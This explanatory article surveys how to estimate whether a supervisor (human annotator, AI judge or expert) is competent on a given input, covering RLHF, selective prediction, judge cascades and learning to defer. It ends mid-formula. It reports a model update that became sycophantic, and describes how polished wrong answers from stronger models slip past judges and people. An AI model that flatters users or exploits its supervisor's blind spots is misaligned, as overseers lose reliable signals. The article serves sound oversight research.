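# Deciding when a supervisor is competent enough to be trusted on a given input

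## What does it mean for a supervisor to be competent on one input?

Developers train modern AI models partly on judgments. A language model first learns to predict text from very large collections. People or other AI models then judge its output as right or wrong, harmful or harmless, or better or worse than an alternative, and further training makes the approved kind of output more common. The *student* is the model in training, and the *supervisor* is the person, group or model whose judgments the training uses. Those judgments take two forms. A *label* is an answer the student should learn to give for an input, such as "spam" for an email. A *reward* is a score for the student's own output, and training pushes the student towards higher scores.

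Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat models, turns labels into rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a process in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and can then score any response. The student is trained to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the usual statistical model, an annotator picks response 1 over response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the hidden qualities of the two responses and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. No later step checks the picks against the truth, so the student learns the annotators' mistakes too.

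Automatic checkers have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers and AI judges, and notes that a widely used training algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. In one of those studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the student worse than it began, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy is only a rough guide, though, because random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that the student can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it.

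OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to the widely used GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). The same users can judge some things well and others poorly. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is weak evidence that the answer was good.

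### Competence, and the average that hides it

*Competence* is the probability that the supervisor's judgment is correct on a given input:

c(x) = P(judgment correct | input x)

A verdict is correct if it agrees with the *ground truth*, the right judgment, which is known only where someone has established it reliably. A single verdict is either right or wrong, but we can still speak of a probability of being correct, because the same person may judge the same case differently next week and because nobody can distinguish the case from certain others. c(x) is the share of correct verdicts across repeated judgments of the case and of those indistinguishable from it.

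Most reports of a supervisor's quality give one average, which can hide large differences in accuracy between inputs. Suppose a supervisor judges 900 inputs. On 800 of them, the supervisor is right 95% of the time and makes 40 mistakes. On the other 100, perhaps because they need specialist knowledge, the supervisor is right only half the time and makes 50 mistakes. The overall accuracy is 90%, which matches neither group, and more than half of the 90 mistakes come from one ninth of the inputs.

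*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) contains an early formulation of this for RLHF. Many models of human feedback include a "rationality" parameter β, so that a teacher prefers option 1 with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the qualities of the two options. If the options differ in quality by 1, a teacher with β = 0 picks the better one half the time, a teacher with β = 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 95% of the time. Earlier work mostly used one β for all teachers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman made β a function of both the teacher and the pair of options. They defined the expertise problem as finding the right teacher for each question without seeing those functions.

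They then simulated four teachers, each expert in a different region of two simple control tasks. When the learning algorithm chose teachers at random, a simulated walker ended training with an average reward of 259. When it always asked the most expert teacher, the average was 890. On the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756, but the spread between runs was almost as large as the gain. These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a prediction, because the experimenters gave the algorithm the true β values, which they point out are not accessible with real people. Some questions also fell between the regions, where no teacher was expert, so choosing a better teacher could not help much.

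Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, later examined two public sets of ratings from real annotators. In one, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Such inconsistency was not limited to a few careless people. When an annotator rated two equivalent requests, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, although this test had only three pairs of requests.

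Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the harm ratings into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, to see where the inconsistency came from. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance of random sets of the same size drawn from that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings drawn at random. Differences between themes contributed a variance of 0.036 to this ratio, compared with 0.008 for differences between annotators. Race, sex, age, education, income, politics and psychological scores predicted almost none of the variation. This suggests that screening annotators by these traits would do little to reduce inconsistency, which depends much more on the subject matter.

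Part of the 0.036 may reflect the material and not the people, because a theme that mixes mild requests with appalling ones will produce scattered ratings even from a perfectly steady annotator. The theme effect is also common to all annotators. Personal strengths of the kind that Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated, where one person is sound on privacy and another on self-harm, would be part of the remaining variance of 0.026, mixed with noise. Consistency is also necessary for competence but not sufficient. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, someone who misreads the instructions in the same way every time is consistent but wrong. Still, both papers are evidence against giving each annotator a single reliability score. Liu and colleagues reach the same view in their survey, noting that one annotator can be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others.

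### The student chooses the answer

With a label, the supervisor looks at an input and answers it. With a reward, the supervisor looks at an input together with an answer that the student has supplied. Competence then depends on both:

c(x, a) = P(judgment correct | input x, answer a)

If the student gives answer a to input x with probability π(a | x), then c(x) is the average of c(x, a) weighted by π(a | x). These weights change as the student trains, so c(x) can change even if the supervisor and the question stay the same.

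Suppose that a supervisor approves correct solutions to a certain problem 90% of the time, rejects clumsy wrong solutions 95% of the time, and rejects polished wrong solutions only 20% of the time. If a student's solutions are 50% correct, 45% clumsy and wrong, and 5% polished but wrong, the supervisor's competence on this problem is 0.89. Suppose a later version of the student makes just as many mistakes but has learned to polish them, so that 5% of its solutions are clumsy and wrong and 45% are polished but wrong. The supervisor's competence on the same problem falls to 0.59.

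In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the gap is not explained by the stronger model's errors falling on harder problems. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, whereas strong models tended to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument.

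A *false acceptance* occurs when a supervisor approves a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate was 32% for the weak model's answers and 83% for the strong model's. Judges recognised correct solutions more readily on easy problems, but their success in catching wrong ones followed no clear trend with difficulty. An estimate based only on the question would therefore miss much of what determines false acceptance. Zhou and colleagues' result shows that c(x, a) varies widely with a. It does not show that training will push a student towards the bad values, because they compared separate models rather than one student at successive stages of training.

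### How good is an estimate of competence?

The true c(x) is unknown wherever the ground truth is unknown. A developer can instead use a *competence estimate*, a number computed without the correct answer. It can come from the supervisor's own confidence, from a separate model that has learned where the supervisor fails, or from the pattern of agreement among several supervisors. The 900-input example is enough to define the usual measures of quality.

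An estimate that assigns 0.95 to each of the 800 easier inputs and 0.5 to each of the 100 harder ones is perfectly *calibrated*, because 95% of the judgments given 0.95 are right and half of those given 0.5 are right. An estimate that assigns 0.9 to every input is also calibrated, since 90% of all the judgments are right, but it is useless for telling the easier inputs from the harder ones.

The missing property is *discrimination*, which researchers usually measure with a statistic called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5, as does the constant estimate. The estimate with two levels gives 0.75. It cannot do better because 40 of the mistakes are on easier inputs, where they get the same score as the right judgments.

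If a developer uses only the judgments on the 800 easier inputs, the *coverage*, or share of inputs on which a judgment is used, is 89%. The *selective risk*, or error rate among the judgments used, is 5%, compared with 10% at full coverage. The developer could pay for *audits* of the 100 harder inputs, each of which reveals the ground truth for one input. Auditing all 100 would uncover 50 mistakes, while auditing 100 of the easier inputs at random would uncover about five.

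### When to use a judgment

How high must competence be before a judgment is worth using? The standard answer is Chow's rule, which goes back to a 1970 paper by C. Chow on systems that may decline to classify an input. Let L be the cost of training on a wrong label and W the cost of withholding the judgment, for example the price of an audit or the loss of a training example. A correct label costs nothing. Using the judgment then has an expected cost of (1 − c) × L, and withholding it costs W. The judgment is worth using when

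(1 − c) × L < W, or equivalently c > 1 − W/L.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives a short proof. The overall loss is an average over inputs, and the decision on one input affects only that input's share, so choosing the option with the lower loss on each input minimizes the overall loss.

If a wrong label costs the same as a withheld one, the threshold is zero and the developer should use every judgment, coin flips included. If a wrong label costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 0.9. For the 900 inputs, with the cost of withholding set at 1, the totals are these:

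| Policy | Wrong label costs 1 | Wrong label costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Use all 900 judgments | 90 | 900 |
| Withhold the 100 on harder inputs | 140 | 500 |
| Withhold all 900 | 900 | 900 |

The last column shows that a developer who knew only the average accuracy of 90% would have no reason to prefer using the supervisor's judgments on every input to using none of them. Knowing how competent the supervisor is on each input reduces the figure in that column by almost half.

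The estimate only needs to be accurate near the rule's threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a yes-or-no question where withholding costs a fifth as much as an error. A "yes" then needs a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Soen's version also allows different mistakes to have different costs. If a false acceptance costs 10 and a wrongful rejection costs 2, an approval needs a competence above 0.9 and a rejection only above 0.5, provided the estimate refers to the verdict actually given.

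Often nobody can say how many hours of an expert's time a wrong label is worth. A developer can instead set a limit on selective risk and seek the highest coverage within it, or fix the coverage and seek the lowest risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both of these formulations lead to the same kind of policy as weighing errors against expert time, which is to accept a judgment when its expected loss is below some threshold and withhold it when the loss is above. If the coverage is fixed, the estimates of expected loss only have to rank the inputs correctly, so only discrimination matters, whereas weighing errors against expert time requires estimates that are calibrated at the threshold.

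All of this assumes that c has been determined before the decision. In the example of the polished mistakes, suppose a wrong label is five times as bad as a withheld one, so the judgment should be used only when c is above 0.8. Early in training, the supervisor's competence on the problem is 0.89, and using the judgment is correct. Later it is 0.59, and the expected loss from using the judgment is about twice that from withholding it, but a developer who still relies on the early figure will keep using the judgment.

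## Does a supervisor know when it is wrong?

The easiest estimate of a supervisor's competence to get is its own confidence. A person can report being 80% sure of a verdict, and a language model acting as a judge assigns a probability to each possible verdict. These figures are often too high, but they are useful if the supervisor tends to be less confident when wrong than when right.

*Selective prediction* uses this tendency by pairing a predictor, here the supervisor, with a rule that withholds its least confident answers. The developer sets a confidence threshold and uses only the judgments that meet it. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if confidence is informative, selective risk. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. Researchers had studied such rules for some 60 years before *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*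 (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied them to modern networks.

Suppose a developer knows the ground truth for ten of a supervisor's judgments. The table sorts them by confidence, and each row shows what the coverage and selective risk would be if the threshold were set at that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Judgment | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
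| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.82 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.77 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A developer who wants a risk of at most 15% would set the threshold at 0.77 and use seven of the ten judgments. The supervisor is overconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 70%, but this does not affect the curve, which depends only on the order of the judgments. That order is decent, since the right judgment has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong judgment, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The confident mistake in the fourth row raises the risk most, because every threshold that gives more than 30% coverage includes it.

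### Choosing a threshold that holds up

The 14% risk at the threshold of 0.77 rests on one mistake in seven judgments. If the supervisor were really wrong on 52% of such cases, a sample of seven would still contain at most one mistake about 5% of the time. The developer also picked this threshold because it looked good on these ten cases, which makes the 14% more flattering still. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure deals with both problems. Applied to a supervisor, it goes as follows:

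1. Collect cases with known ground truth from the same source as the cases on which the supervisor will later work. Record the supervisor's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Choose a target for the selective risk, such as 5%, and a small probability δ of missing it.
3. For a candidate threshold, count the n judgments that pass it and the k mistakes among them.
4. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer mistakes in n judgments would have a probability of only δ. This is the solution of Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The rate b is an upper bound on the true error rate.
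5. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. If not, try a higher one.
6. Because each threshold tried is another chance to be lucky, divide δ in step 4 by the number of thresholds the search will try. The search halves the range each time, so 5,000 labelled cases need only 13 tries.

More labelled cases give a tighter bound. With δ at 5% and a single threshold, 10 mistakes in 100 judgments give a bound of about 16%, while 100 mistakes in 1,000 give about 12%. Showing that the risk is below 5% takes at least 59 judgments, even if none of them is wrong.

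With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure yields a threshold whose true selective risk is within the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. Using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% at 78% coverage. On fresh images the error rate was 0.92%.

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a poor one, because a poor score only reduces coverage. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the network's highest output was a good score, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. Another score, based on how much the output varied when the experimenters randomly switched off parts of the network, had an error rate of more than 20% at the same coverage.

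Like overall accuracy, the guaranteed risk is an average, so it can be low even if the supervisor is confident and usually wrong on a small group of inputs. The guarantee also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. This assumption fails when training changes the student's answers or when someone chooses inputs to mislead the supervisor.

### AI judges that may abstain

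*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied selective prediction to language models that pick the better of two answers. The target was agreement with human annotators, or with the majority choice where several people had judged the same pair. The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and the small open model Mistral-7B, and newer models have long since overtaken all three.

The judges' raw confidence only weakly predicted whether they agreed with people. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time. The probability it assigned to its verdict predicted this agreement with an AUROC of 0.64, and the confidence it stated when asked had an AUROC of only 0.55.

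Jung and colleagues' alternative, *simulated annotators*, imitates a panel of people. The judge reads five past choices by one real annotator and predicts which of two new answers that annotator would prefer. This is repeated for five annotators, and the probabilities are averaged. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.7. For GPT-4-turbo, this method raised the AUROC to 0.72 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10.

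It is less clear that imitating people helps. When the experimenters replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, the AUROC on the chatbot answers was still 0.71, so most of the gain there seems to come from averaging over varied prompts. On a second dataset, of summaries of online posts, random choices gave almost no improvement in AUROC over the raw probability, while the annotators' real choices gave a small one.

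Jung and colleagues set the threshold by starting with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and lowering it step by step until the upper bound on disagreement exceeds the target. They use the last threshold whose bound stays within the target. The search can choose a threshold whose true risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. They therefore don't need to divide δ among the thresholds.

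They then put the three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judges every case and keeps those on which it is confident enough. The rest go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and the cases on which it is not confident enough go to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo is not confident enough either, the system abstains. The experimenters calibrate a separate threshold for each judge, using only the labelled cases that the earlier judges passed on, and allot a third of δ to each. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it meets the target if all three do.

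The experimenters repeated the process on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labelled comparisons for calibration. They set δ to 10%, so at least 90% of the runs should meet the target. The table gives the results for the summaries, where the target was 90% agreement, and for chatbot conversations, where it was 85%.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chat: coverage | Chat: runs that met the target |
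|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every case | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence taken at face value | 90% | 42% | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold with no allowance for chance | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Cascade with calibrated thresholds | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

The third row shows why the upper bound matters. A threshold that just meets the target on the labelled cases fails on new ones about half the time, whereas the cascade met the target in 91% of runs with about the same coverage. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the judgments that the cascade accepted on the chat data, which kept its cost low. The cascade covered 79% of cases at a lower target of 80% agreement, slightly above what GPT-4-turbo achieved on its own.

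Jung and colleagues also calibrated the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63% to 55%, but 91% of the runs still met the target. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to evaluate a new model, although the test did not include a model being trained against the judge.

Later work found a confidence score that takes less compute and works better. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, which inflates their confidence. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the two probabilities for each answer. If a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is 0.55, which is close to undecided. Across four judges and three datasets, this score had an AUROC between 0.69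 and 0.82. The judges' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than chance. For one mid-sized judge on one dataset, the new score reached 0.78, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators.

With disagreement limited to 10%, coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on its hardest dataset to 98% for a larger one on an easier dataset. SCOPE's guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of *Trust or Escalate* because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, not with high probability for the particular set a developer has.

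### More than two candidate answers

Developers often want a judge to pick the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that as the number of candidates grows, the judge's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether people would agree with its choice. The judge has to spread its probability over all the candidates, so even a clear favourite may get a modest share.

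One way to test whether a supervisor's confidence is informative is to compare 20 confidence thresholds in pairs and count how often the stricter threshold gives lower agreement with people. This fraction is 0 if stricter thresholds never do worse and about 0.5 if confidence is uninformative. For Qwen2.5-72B on summaries, it rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20. For the smaller Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, it rose from 0.24 to 0.46, so the model's confidence had become almost uninformative.

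Their remedy has two stages. The first reduces the candidates to a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer. For each labelled case, the experimenters note where the judge ranked the preferred answer. If they have 99 labelled cases and want the shortlist to contain the preferred answer 90% of the time, they sort the 99 ranks from best to worst and take the 90th. If that rank is 3, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three. This is a form of *conformal prediction*, which uses labelled cases to decide how large a set of answers must be to include the right one at a chosen rate.

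In the second stage, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist. Its confidence is now the margin between its top two answers, and the experimenters calibrate a threshold on this margin using the same step-by-step search. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the final answer agrees with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time when the system does not abstain.

With ten candidates, the strongest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people on only 54–60% of cases when it had to answer all of them. A one-stage method using the same kind of margin covered 50–58% of cases and met the 81% target in 72–79% of runs. The two-stage method covered 64–72% of cases and met the target in at least 95% of runs.

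The gain in coverage is easier to explain than the one-stage method's failures. According to the argument for the step-by-step search, a score that ranks cases badly should make the search stop early and lose coverage, but the accepted judgments should still meet the target about as often as promised. Some of the failures may therefore come from how Li and colleagues implemented the one-stage method. Their own 81% guarantee also needs the extra assumption that a larger margin does not make the shortlist more likely to have missed the human favourite. They checked this only empirically.

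### Agreement with people is not truth

The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate*, SCOPE and Localize-Then-Decide all concern agreement with human raters. If the raters share a mistake, a judge that repeats it counts as correct.

In one example from *Trust or Escalate*, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One chatbot replies only that he was a great electrical engineer. The other gives a full paragraph, which refers to Tesla as "she" throughout and credits him with being the first person to send information by radio. Mistral-7B, the weakest judge, was confident enough to choose the paragraph without escalating, and every human annotator chose it too. The paragraph may well be the more helpful answer, but this agreement is not evidence that its claims are true.

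The judges' abstentions have the same limitation. Jung and colleagues collected new annotations for 600 of the chat comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the cascade accepted, compared with 82% on those where it abstained. The cascade was therefore good at finding cases that people dispute, which is different from finding cases where they are wrong.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures judges against factual correctness instead. The judge sees a question and a proposed answer, without a reference answer, and decides whether the proposed answer is right. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. The ground truth contains some errors of its own, because it comes mainly from another model comparing each proposed answer with a reference answer.

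Coverage depended heavily on web access. With an allowed error rate of 20%, an 8-billion-parameter judge without web access covered 59% of one set of trivia answers but only 3–7% of three other sets. With web access, it covered all of the first set and 74–100% of the others. A model the same size as the judge wrote these answers. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them, the judge's coverage with web access fell to 47–48% on the three other sets, and to 1% or less when the allowed error rate was 5%. The judges in this experiment were small, and larger ones generally covered more. Even so, a guarantee of truth can leave a supervisor with very few usable judgments about a student stronger than itself.

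### Do people know what they know?

Researchers have tested human confidence less in this way, but experiments on people working with AI give some evidence about it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. This suggested that people could tell when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps by cross-examining it.

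Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the data and found a simpler possible explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. On exam-style knowledge questions, longer conversations went with worse answers, whereas they might have gone with better ones if cross-examination had been exposing the chatbot's errors. Across 399 conversations, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. In a replication with 400 conversations, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages, and the odds were 15% lower with each extra message.

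This evidence is indirect. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern does not show that the questioning was useless. The data also do not directly show which answers people already knew. On a reading-comprehension task in the same study, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy, although people with the chatbot had outperformed both there too. Recchia and colleagues therefore present the simple strategy only as a plausible explanation of part of the original result.

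The strategy can produce good scores without any ability to evaluate the chatbot. Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows the subject of 40, and gets 38 of those right. Guessing on the other 60 would give the person a total of about 53. The chatbot is right on 75% of both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions, so it would score 75 alone. If the person accepts the chatbot's answers on the 60 unfamiliar questions, the combined score is 38 + 45 = 83, which beats both. But the person has then accepted all 15 of the chatbot's wrong answers on those questions, a false acceptance rate of 100% where supervision is most needed. If the chatbot improves to 95% on both kinds of question, the score is 95 with or without the person. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Confirmation Bias*, the published version of the work, that the strategy fails as oversight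 when models become more capable.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer unaided, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI's initial answer was right on three quarters of them. In the first experiment, 192 people answered, talked to a chatbot and then answered again. Their unaided accuracy was about 55% overall and 60% on the questions where they said they were doing more than guessing, so their confidence was only a weak sign that they were right. After the conversation, their accuracy was 71%, below the chatbot's 75%.

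Participants showed some ability to detect the chatbot's errors. When its answer was wrong, they still moved towards it, but only about half as far, measured in log-odds, as when it was right. Participants who first read the chatbot's arguments for both options were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but that comparison was not planned, and the arguments did not improve accuracy overall.

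In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, doing about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Both groups were right on about 74% of questions, and the suggestions made no significant difference. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 of the others, but ten people are too few to estimate reliably how common such high scorers are.

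The most worrying result is that participants' research made them, on average, more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Participants reported their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after their research. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

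Any threshold on human confidence can fail, because a person who has read a convincing wrong answer may report enough confidence to pass it. Giving that person more time may make matters worse. A developer could record the person's confidence before revealing the student's answer, so that the answer cannot inflate it, but this would estimate only c(x), not c(x, a).

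## Can a separate model learn where a supervisor fails?

A developer can't use a supervisor's confidence to detect mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently. But those mistakes may follow a pattern, which a separate model can learn from a record of the supervisor's past judgments with known ground truth. For example, a radiologist's record might show many errors on one type of scan, even when the radiologist felt sure. The model can then estimate the radiologist's competence on new scans without asking the radiologist.

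Most research on such models comes from *learning to defer*, in which a system decides for each input whether to answer itself or hand the case to an expert. A hospital might let a classifier read the routine scans and send the rest to a radiologist. To train the system, the developer needs the input x, the ground truth y and the expert's answer m for each past case.

### When to hand a case over

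Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the system with two functions. The classifier h(x) gives an answer. The rejector r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case to the expert and 0 if it keeps it. If every mistake costs the same, the system's expected loss is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. The first term counts the classifier's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's mistakes on the others.

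To minimize this loss, the classifier should pick the most probable class, and the system should hand over the case when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x),

where the maximum is over the classes k. The left side is the expert's competence, c(x).

Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right on 80% of such inputs. The classifier would be wrong 40% of the time and the expert 20%, so the system should hand over the case. If the top class had a probability of 0.9, the system should keep the case, even with the same expert. If that probability were only 0.4, the system should hand over the case even to an expert who is right 45% of the time. Deferring therefore shows only that the expert is better than the classifier, which may be very bad.

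Chow's rule is the special case in which handing over always carries the same penalty. Here the penalty is the expert's chance of being wrong, which varies. It can also include the expert's time. If that time counts as a tenth of a mistake, handing over the first case is still worthwhile, because 0.8 − 0.1 is more than 0.6.

One way to build such a system is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this works if both models are flexible enough, but they give an example with two groups of data where it fails. No straight line separates the classes in the larger group, but the expert is always right there, while a straight line is enough for the smaller group. A linear classifier trained on all the data compromises between the groups and does badly on both. If the classifier is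 trained together with the rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, it can ignore the larger group and learn the smaller one.

### A loss for training both parts together

The number of mistakes changes in jumps as a network's settings change, so it gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Researchers instead minimize a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag's network has one output for each class and one for "defer". A function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities q that sum to 1. The loss on one training case is

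−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer).

The first term is the usual loss for classifiers, which is small if the network gives the true class a high probability. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and is small if the network gives "defer" a high probability. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and minimizing it lowers the probability of "defer" along with those of the wrong classes. If the expert was right, minimizing the loss splits the probability between the true class and "defer".

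Averaged over all cases like x, the loss is

−Σ P(y = k | x) · log q(k) − c · log q(defer).

The weights on the logarithms sum to 1 + c, because the class probabilities sum to 1. The loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight, so q(k) = P(y = k | x)/(1 + c) and q(defer) = c/(1 + c). In the example, the weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 sum to 1.8, so the loss is lowest at outputs of 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.44. "Defer" is the largest, so the network hands over the case. Dividing the weights by 1 + c doesn't change which is largest, so a network that minimizes this loss always follows the optimal rule. Researchers call this property *consistency*.

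A developer who wants to know the expert's competence has to undo the division. If p is the probability on "defer", then p = c/(1 + c), and solving for c gives

c = p/(1 − p).

In the example this is 0.44/0.56, or 0.8. Reading p itself as the competence would give 0.44.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines a flaw in the formula, which can give a competence above 1. An expert who is always right has c = 1 and therefore p = 0.5, so p should never be higher than that. But nothing in the network enforces this limit, and a p of 0.6 gives a competence of 1.5. Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right on 75% of photographs from five categories and 20% of those from another five. The formula gave a competence above 1 on 39.4% of the test photographs.

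Capping the estimates at 1 left an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between estimated and actual competence, and the estimates tended to be too high. Using p directly was much worse. In a second simulation, with an expert who was always right on seven categories and guessed on three, the average gap was 37 points for p and 3 points for the capped formula.

Consistency does not prevent any of this. It guarantees the right decision only if training reaches the exact minimum, and a network can make the right decision without reaching it. When p is 0.6, deferring may well be correct, but the estimate of 1.5 is useless for deciding whether to trust the expert's label.

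### Fitting the expert's competence separately

Verma and Nalisnick's repair, the *one-versus-all* loss, treats each output as the answer to its own yes-or-no question. The outputs no longer share a total of 1. If g is the raw "defer" output, its part of the loss is

log(1 + e^(−g)) if the expert was right, and log(1 + e^g) if the expert was wrong.

This is ordinary logistic regression on whether the expert was right. The competence estimate is σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The loss is still consistent, and in the first simulation it cut the calibration gap from 7.6 points to 3.0.

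Another test used 10,015 photographs of skin lesions of seven kinds. The "expert" was a neural network that was also given information about the patient and was right 74% of the time. On a measure of the distance between the estimated and true error rates, where 0 is perfect, the one-versus-all loss scored 8 and the original loss 27. A drawback of the one-versus-all loss is that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1, but the system was at least as accurate overall as with the original loss.

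More problems appear when there are several experts. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the original loss by giving each expert its own "defer" output and loss term. At the optimum, all the outputs are divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' competences. If we add an exact copy of the expert to the example, this divisor rises from 1.8 to 2.6 and the output for the top class falls from 0.33 to 0.23, although the copy adds no information. Each correct expert also adds a term to the loss, so the cases that many experts get right have the most influence on training.

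Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, avoid this by keeping a softmax for the classes and fitting each expert's competence separately. For J experts, the loss is

−log q(y) − (λ/J) · Σ [ tⱼ log uⱼ + (1 − tⱼ) log(1 − uⱼ) ].

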